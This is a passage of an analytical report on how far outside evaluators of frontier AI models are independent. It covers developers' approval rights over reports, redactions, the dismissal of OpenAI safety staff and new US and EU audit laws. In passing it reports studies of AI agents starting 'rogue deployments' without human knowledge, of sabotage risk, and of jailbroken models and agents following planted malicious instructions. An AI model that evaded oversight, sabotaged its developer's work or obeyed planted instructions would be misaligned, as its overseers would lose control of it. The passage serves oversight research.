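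The same month, the US Librarian of Congress declined to exempt this kind of research from the copyright law against bypassing technical protections. The Copyright Office reasoned that the obstacles came mainly from the platforms' control over accounts, which an exemption would not remove. Whether such research can go ahead therefore depends largely on the developers. In 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* still listed lost access and legal threats among the risks researchers face, and US law still appears to lack a general safe harbour for them.

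Developers could reasonably object that a safe harbour would give cover to criminals. In the logs, a person trying to extract a recipe for a weapon looks much the same as a person testing whether the model would provide one. Registering researchers in advance would help to tell them apart, but a developer that ran the register could turn away its critics, so a university or a public body would be a better choice to run it.

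Even with a safe harbour, uninvited evaluators would not have the unprotected model, the training records or any time to test before release. They would be in the same position as the team in the first hospital test, but with more than a week to work. They could show that a safeguard fails, a valuable finding that the developer might prefer not to hear, but they could not show how capable the model is without the safeguard.

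## Who decides what is published

Evaluators who test a public model without the developer's invitation can publish whatever they find. Evaluators who get access from the developer can learn far more, but they usually sign an agreement that limits what they may disclose.

### From the draft to the public

Evaluators sign a confidentiality agreement before they have seen anything. Reuters has seen a contract under which an evaluation firm may not publish confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. Much of what an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so the clause can cover the evaluator's findings as well as ordinary business secrets. ARC Evals could not tell outsiders what it had found under its early agreements, so the public learned only what the developers chose to publish.

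The developer then reviews the draft. METR began its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required that it review and approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

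OpenAI's right to block publication matters even if OpenAI never used it. METR judged Sol to be below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement partly because of private benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had suggested that Sol met the threshold, OpenAI could have blocked METR from publishing that conclusion. A reassuring report is therefore weaker evidence when the developer could have blocked an alarming one. Suppose outsiders evaluate 100 models and find a serious problem in 10, and developers block half of those 10 reports. The public sees 95 reports, about 5% of which describe a serious problem, and readers can't tell from them that the true rate is 10%.

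OpenAI also reviewed METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. METR's Lucas Sato wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on August 1. He wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report not intended as formal oversight.

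The checklist was part of METR's evidence, though. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to it made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The redaction left METR's conclusion intact but made it harder for readers to check.

METR's next report on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was more useful in this respect because it summarised the assurances in a table, so readers could see what METR was taking on trust. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

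A developer's comments can also soften a report without removing a finding. After OpenAI gave feedback on the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, according to Reuters. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The investigators stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Many people read only the summary of a long report, so a change of emphasis can affect what they learn almost as much as a deletion.

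METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes similar pressures. METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but not make it highly robust. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy.

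The companies still had a good deal of influence. Each decided which of its non-public information METR could use, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Each could also withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether any companies started besides the four that finished.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, as any careful editor might. Its decision not to invite obvious comparisons between the four companies is harder to accept, because a regulator or customer would particularly want to know which was doing worst.

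OpenAI took part in that pilot, yet the following month METR again needed OpenAI's approval to publish the Sol evaluation. Better terms for one project evidently do not carry over to the next, even between the same two organisations.

Publication can also come too late to influence a decision. METR and Redwood finished testing OpenAI's monitoring system on August 11, 2026, but their report came out ten weeks later, on October 22, according to METR's list of updates. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report on October 20 and November 5. Neither case shows that a developer caused the delay, and it makes sense to fix a flaw in a monitoring system before describing it in public. The FrontierMath contract is a clearer case of deliberate delay because it barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until around the launch of o3.

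For some evaluations, the public gets only a summary in the developer's system card, and the developer chooses what to include. Such a summary can still be clearer than the evaluator's own report on some points. Sato agreed that this was true of the GPT-5 system card's description of which version of the model METR had tested. But readers could compare the two accounts only because METR had also published its own report.

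### The talks over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". The following month, Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks who said that as recently as October 5 both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8.

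The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal would have had company employees watch the evaluators as they worked. Another would have barred anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This second restriction would be modest if it applied to individuals but severe if it applied to whole organisations, because only a few organisations are qualified to do this work.

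Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but that with new firms it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

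Anthropic's answer therefore confirmed part of the story, because the company does want approval over newcomers' reports. OpenAI's answer is harder to reconcile with the notice on the Sol evaluation, which mentioned approval of the whole post less than four months earlier. OpenAI may have changed its position, or it may have meant something narrower, because a company that must consent to the publication of every confidential detail can block a finding without approving the full text.

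Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety at OpenAI until that autumn, has given a related account under his own name. In a statement that Zvi quotes, he recalled hearing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Sam Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. This supports the claim that the talks were difficult, but he was describing access, not editing.

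OpenAI's November agreements let it request redactions of confidential material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had dictated different terms to each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR's accounts of how it edited its reports support her claim.

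### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may share information with them much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models.

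Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when a question requires them. The six METR evaluators work under binding agreements and do not share their material with the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. These restrictions address the concern about leaks while still allowing METR to work with Anthropic's rivals.

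METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only within narrow categories fixed in advance. According to the announcement, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may also describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

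Readers who find a gap in a report cannot tell whether it hides the number of chips in a data centre or a serious accident. If METR writes that Anthropic removed something they need to judge the risk, they know to trust the rest of the report less. The prospect of such a statement also gives Anthropic a reason not to stretch the categories of information it may remove.

However, METR can only complain about a redaction. No third party settles its disputes with Anthropic, and the disputed passage stays hidden in the meantime. METR may also be reluctant to complain. In the Frontier Risk Report, it admitted that it had challenged relatively few redactions because it needed good working relationships.

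If reviewers routinely gave a verdict on every redaction, each verdict would be less of an accusation. METR has already done this once, in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had made five redactions and labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR (2026) found that one of the four labelled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. It judged that publishing the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but had a reservation about some of the information in one of them.

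Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, because they report to a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR has no such regulator behind it, so it depends much more on being able to publish.

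METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge | None |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

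Anthropic gives newer partners less access and less freedom to publish until they have shown that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. To protect its secrets, Anthropic would only need to check drafts and redact confidential material. Lack of skill is a better reason to limit publication, since an incompetent report could mislead the public. But a company is a poor judge of who is competent to criticise its own model, and it could always publish a reply.

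SecureBio is in a particularly awkward position because its own principles give a developer no authority to remove results for being unfavourable, while Anthropic's approval right could let the company hold back an entire review. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next. Although it is the outside specialist checking Anthropic's claims about these weapons, it currently has the weakest publication rights in the scheme. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

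### Hazardous details and trade secrets

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious people and some could help competitors. Laboratory protocols, working computer exploits and prompts that defeat a safeguard could help malicious people. Details of model architecture, training methods and computing power would mostly help competitors.

An evaluator can usually remove a hazardous detail and keep the finding. For example, it could report that a model corrected the mistakes in eight of ten steps of a dangerous procedure, but not name the steps. A specialist would find it harder to tell whether those steps were difficult, but most readers would lose little they needed.

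A trade secret can be harder to separate from a finding because the conclusion may depend on it. METR's late-2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is an example. METR put the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes. Its pessimistic estimate of what OpenAI's models might reach in the next six months was 13 hours and 25 minutes, and it thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours. METR considered that too low for the catastrophic risks it was examining, which were AI systems greatly accelerating AI research or surviving on their own outside human control.

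A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the rate of improvement. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as in one of the trends METR used, it reaches 2.7 × 2^(6/4), or about 7.6 hours, after six months. If the developer plans a much larger training run and the horizon doubles every two months instead, it reaches 2.7 × 2^(6/2), or about 21.6 hours, above the 20-hour line. To choose between these rates, a reader would need to know the company's plans for computing power and training, which companies guard closely.

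In its table of assurances, METR included an entry on this point but stated only that OpenAI had shared confidential information related to METR's assumptions. Readers could not tell how strongly that information supported the forecast.

The same problem arose in November 2026, when Anthropic redacted passages from METR's review of the pace of its AI development. Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as commercial secrets, but readers would want those details to help judge how fast its models will improve. A person familiar with past dealings with the labs told Reuters that this kind of overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

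One redaction in the Opus 4.6 report is accurately described as "commercially sensitive", a broader category than either trade secrets or hazardous details. It would also cover evidence that a model often deceives its users. METR saw no abuse in that case, but a contract that allowed redaction on this ground alone would let a developer remove almost any finding that might drive away customers.

### What a report should contain

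METR says STREAM, the standard for developers' reports on their own chemical and biological tests, is meant to let companies show that those tests were rigorous. Under the standard, developers should explain how a test relates to a threat, how it was built and graded, and how they drew out the model's abilities. They should also report how the model and people performed, and their own interpretation of the results.

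Without details of this kind, nobody outside Anthropic could have found the flaw in the upper threshold of its Opus 4 bioweapons trial.

The Canadian government has published advice for evaluators of every kind, as part of a series by members of the International Network. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED is Canada's industry and science department) recommends as much openness as possible by default. At a minimum, evaluators should state:

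- what the test was for and which uses of the model it applies to
- what they measured and how
- which model or system they tested, and with what settings
- how uncertain the results are and where they may not apply
- any potential conflicts of interest

ISED recommends that evaluators withhold dangerous content in test questions, techniques for defeating safeguards, and enough of the test set to keep future models from training on it. Instead of publishing dangerous questions, an evaluator can explain how it created and validated them and perhaps publish harmless synthetic examples. In ISED's view, evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce contamination substantially, because developers can use published questions to generate similar training data.

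These grounds for withholding do not include trade secrets, which cause many of the disputes between evaluators and developers, so the advice is of limited help to an evaluator negotiating a contract. ISED's distinction between three audiences could still be useful. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments or independent overseers get more sensitive material, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix problems.

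ISED is mainly concerned with hazardous material, but the same approach could work for trade secrets. For METR's forecast, a government institute could have seen OpenAI's confidential information and said publicly whether it supported METR's assumptions. OpenAI has agreed to something similar with Transluce, whose unredacted report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But that committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so it is a weaker check than an outside body.

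The best available measurement of reporting covers AI evaluations in general rather than system cards under STREAM. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic item needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or temperature setting. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for.

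Where developers and outside evaluators had both reported comparable results, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' contained none. Independence evidently does not guarantee a complete report. Readers could also rarely compare two sources, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

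These figures probably overstate the amount of missing information. Reuel and colleagues collected much of their data automatically from public databases, so a field may be empty because the detail was in a document their software did not read. Their collection also consists largely of ordinary benchmarks, and a system card may describe a biological trial in far more detail than a leaderboard gives about a mathematics test. Counting how many cards meet each STREAM criterion would answer the question more directly.

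### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on employees to tell them what the documents leave out. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said an internal investigation found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

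Balesni and Korbak link their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak, who had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes he was really dismissed because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

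Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. She still thinks other staff will see the dismissals as a warning not to raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups.

The three published a letter urging OpenAI's safety leadership to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and support open discussion between internal and external safety researchers. They wrote that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues.

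OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders wrote in an October 9 statement that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described (reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They agreed with the letter on monitoring and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

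Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the former employees cannot prove what someone told them in a call. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and employees who broke clear rules could sincerely believe they were dismissed for something else. But OpenAI's last point does not rule out that contact with evaluators was one of the reasons for the dismissals.

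Balesni and Korbak both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship. In November it announced METR as one of four assessors, though with a narrower scope than METR had proposed.

Current OpenAI employees still have to decide what they can safely tell an evaluator. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague, apart from a few listed categories. A similar written rule at OpenAI would protect employees who follow it and make it easier for the company to show that someone had broken it.

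## Who can enforce a standard on developers and evaluators

METR can tell readers that Anthropic has removed information they need from a report, but it cannot make Anthropic restore it. An evaluator that breaks AEF-1 risks only its reputation. For a standard to hold when a party objects, someone must have the power to compel or penalise that party.

### Institutes that need permission

Governments fund AISI in Britain and CAISI (now CAISSI) in the United States, so neither loses income when a developer dislikes a result. Both still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on testing and reducing risks. The British government and OpenAI agreed in a 2025 memorandum to share technical information more closely, but the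 memorandum is not legally binding.

AISI has said since its founding that it is not a regulator and that companies remain responsible for their own release decisions. It can tell a developer that a safeguard is weak, and OpenAI has accepted many such reports. It cannot delay a release or compel a developer to share a model.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that several of them had not yet given the UK AI Safety Institute pre-release access. The agreement set no deadline or penalty, so nobody could enforce it. The companies later cooperated more, but on their own schedule.

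In the United States, an amendment to H.R. 9363 from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation by statute. That would make the center harder to abolish, but a developer could still refuse access unless Congress also gave the center the power to compel it.

### CAISI and DeepSeek

An institute can test a model without the developer's permission if the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with several American ones. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions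 planted by an outsider.

CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which few other evaluators would include in a security test. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The software developer Eric Hartford replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI had found no backdoor or data theft, yet had presented an openly published model as a security threat.

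Hartford's point does not undermine the jailbreaking result. Researchers at the networking company Cisco had found in January 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of 50 harmful prompts. But in the same test, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open model, failed to block 96% of them. Comparing DeepSeek with Llama would have shown almost no difference between the two countries' models, so CAISI's choice of American models affected its message at least as much as its measurements of DeepSeek did.

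CAISI openly advocates for US interests, so a reader can reasonably trust its figures on DeepSeek and still doubt that it would announce an embarrassing result about an American model in the same tone. An institute from a country with no large AI developer to protect could repeat the comparison cheaply because DeepSeek's weights are public.

### The European Code and the Commission's powers

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

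Signatories to the Code promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model for each serious risk, alongside their own staff. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the subject, experience of testing models, suitable information security and, if it has to see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect them. The developer must provide adequate access, information, time and other resources. Under the Code, 20 business days is a reasonable minimum for most risks. The Code also forbids the developer to store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission.

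A developer does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. The second is when it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

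Both exemptions could considerably weaken the rule. For the first, the developer uses its own tests to make the initial judgement about whether its new model is as safe as the old one. For the second, a developer that offers poor terms may truthfully say it found no evaluator, since only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. The Code has no accreditation body that could say whether the developer turned away a competent evaluator.

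The Code is stronger on disclosure to the regulator. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, including any available reports from its outside evaluators, and explain why if no outside evaluator took part. The public may see much less, but officials can at least ask why an exemption applied.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It can demand documents, require access to a model through an interface or to its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply whether or not a developer signed the Code.

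The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers yet. Its contract with METR for advice on loss of control suggests that it is still building the expertise it would need. The power to demand access still affects negotiations between developers and evaluators, because a developer that gives its chosen evaluator very little access now has to consider that the Commission could send another.

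### California regulates the auditors

California signed two laws on September 9, 2026. Neither requires any developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An applicant must show that it is competent and propose its own benchmarks and methods. It must be independent of the party it assesses in operations and management, but it may charge that party a reasonable market rate if the payment does not depend on the results. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report.

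Designation is optional for both auditors and developers. The main incentive is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard the agency identifies counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer that expects lawsuits therefore has some reason to pay for an audit.

The second law, AB 1405, is stricter. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration is mostly a matter of supplying information, such as the auditor's certifications and the standards it applies, and the state has to say prominently that it is not endorsing anyone. But registered auditors take on several duties:

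- They must refuse an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself.
- They may not audit a system or control that they materially designed or operated for the client.
- Nobody may negotiate for a job with the client while working on its audit.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
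- Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they received, and they must keep the supporting records for 10 years.

These rules are stricter than AEF-1. They would have required the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic to end the talks or leave the audit, whereas AEF-1 at most required disclosure. They would also require Accenture to explain why its partnership to sell Claude does not impair its judgement of Anthropic.

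The legislature weakened one rule during drafting. Earlier drafts would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. In the final version, the ban on seeking or accepting such a job applies only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes for an offer can wait until the report is finished.

The larger limitation is that a covered audit is defined as one that checks the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A measurement of a model's time horizon or its knowledge of virology would probably not qualify. METR and SecureBio may therefore be able to do most of their current work without registering or being subject to the state's strictest conflict-of-interest rules.

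If a registered auditor breaks the rules, the agency can investigate, remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following those of their own profession, and the agency passes complaints about them to the state's Board of Accountancy. This is the state's first formal discipline for AI auditors, and an auditor that lost its registration could not do any covered audits.

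The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 in committee as "premature". Its witness argued that there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors and that a registry without them would breed distrust, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. The final text partly reflects this objection, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The Chamber is right that objective standards are lacking, but the conflict-of-interest rules do not need to wait for better test methods, because an auditor should not be negotiating for a job with a client whatever methods are in use.

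### Illinois requires the audit

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an audit every year but does not register or license the auditors. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's enrolled text requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's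 premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

An OpenAI assessor could not demand this kind of access under the November agreements, but SB 315 makes it illegal for a developer to withhold anything the auditor reasonably needs.

However, auditing compliance with the statute mainly means checking that the developer has written a safety framework covering the required topics and has followed it. The developer sets the thresholds and chooses the tests. In the Opus 4 bioweapons trial, for instance, Anthropic used an upper threshold that no result could have reached. An auditor checking that trial against a framework containing the same threshold could have reported full compliance. The developer may also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

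New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does not require third-party audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as sharing a template with the Illinois law and California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law. New York and California require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A developer that makes little use of third parties could apparently meet this requirement by saying so.

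The Illinois auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to a state agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them. Unlike METR at Anthropic, the auditor has no stated right to say publicly whether the redactions were fair.

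No state body has an explicit right to the full report either (DLA Piper, 2026). The legislature seems to have expected that the state might sometimes obtain one, because it exempted unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests. An attorney general who suspected a violation could probably demand the redacted passages in court, but would first have to find grounds for suspicion in the developer's redacted version.

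The same officials must do nearly all the enforcement. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois and New York acts both expressly bar private lawsuits, so someone harmed by a model could not sue under either act over a missing or careless audit.

SB 315 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, but only if they report it to certain people. The list includes state and federal authorities and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not outside auditors or evaluators. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his communications with METR. This part of the law would not have protected those communications. A small amendment adding the statutory auditor to the list would help auditors learn which documents to ask for.

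### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House on July 23, 2026. The bill would combine mandatory audits with licences for auditors, and would add a power that no state has. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out the bill's tiers of developers, all of whom have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

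A developer counts as large if, over the past 36 months, it has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would undergo a yearly audit of compliance with its own framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer, with revenues above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would judge whether the framework itself was good enough and could see unredacted records at any time.

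To be "good enough", the company's precautions should reduce risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier put the yearly chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion at 1%. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so a model with benefits worth $12 billion would pass. At 2%, the expected loss would be $20 billion and the same model would fail. No current evaluation can reliably distinguish 1% from 2%. The definition also allows a very profitable model to carry more risk than a less useful one. That may make economic sense, but it is hard to accept for anyone who bears the risk without sharing the benefit.

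The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set tougher rules for verifiers than any the evaluators have written for themselves. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could license an applicant only after finding that it had shown its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry". This requirement is broader than independence from the developer being assessed, and regulations would have to define it. A strict reading could disqualify both METR, which uses free tokens from developers, and Accenture, which sells developers' products.

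The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A verifier that kept quiet to please a client would therefore risk its business. The rule might lead some verifiers to warn about everything, since the bill lists no equivalent penalty for false alarms, but at present most of the commercial pressure is to keep quiet.

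An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation, compared with $1 million a day for most other breaches.

The Secretary could use this power only when the catastrophe is present or impending. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the idea of IVOs, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before that point. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), an article in the accounting press, similarly argues that oversight would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The complaint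 about records has some force, because an investigator who arrives after an incident has to reconstruct decisions from whatever the company kept.

The FRONTIER Act is not law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced and no further action by early September. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats would then control the House, and Frank Pallone is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, the first of the two committees, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026).

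The bill creates uncertainty for the states even without passing. It would stop them from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting, and its sponsors name SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. If a later Congress passed it in 2027, Illinois might lose its audit requirement before the first audit took place. Large developers would then have to undergo a federal audit within a year of enactment, so the change would cause little delay if the federal rules were issued on schedule.

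### A promise at the White House

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalty for a company that hires a weak auditor or none.

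A public promise can still become legally enforceable if a developer writes it into its safety framework. Under SB 315, a large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it implements that framework. If OpenAI's framework included the accord's promise of an external auditor and OpenAI then failed to appoint one, Illinois could act against it for breaking its own published rules. A cautious legal department would therefore keep the promise out of the framework or word it loosely.

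### Who writes the criteria

An auditor can be fully independent and still have to apply criteria that the developer wrote.

| Regime | Who may evaluate or audit | Who writes the criteria | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes | Government staff and their contractors | The institute | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators the developer finds to be qualified | Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting industry and others, and developers set their own risk thresholds | Signatories only, with exemptions |
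| California | From 2029, registered auditors for covered audits | The auditor proposes methods, and the state agency sets the criteria for designation | No |
| New York | No audit required | The developer | No |
| Illinois | From 2028, any competent third party without a financial interest | The developer, on topics set by statute | Yes, if large |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Federally licensed verifiers, for very large developers | The verifier proposes methods, and the Under Secretary approves them | Yes, if large or very large |
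| White House accord | An external auditor | The companies, in practice | No |

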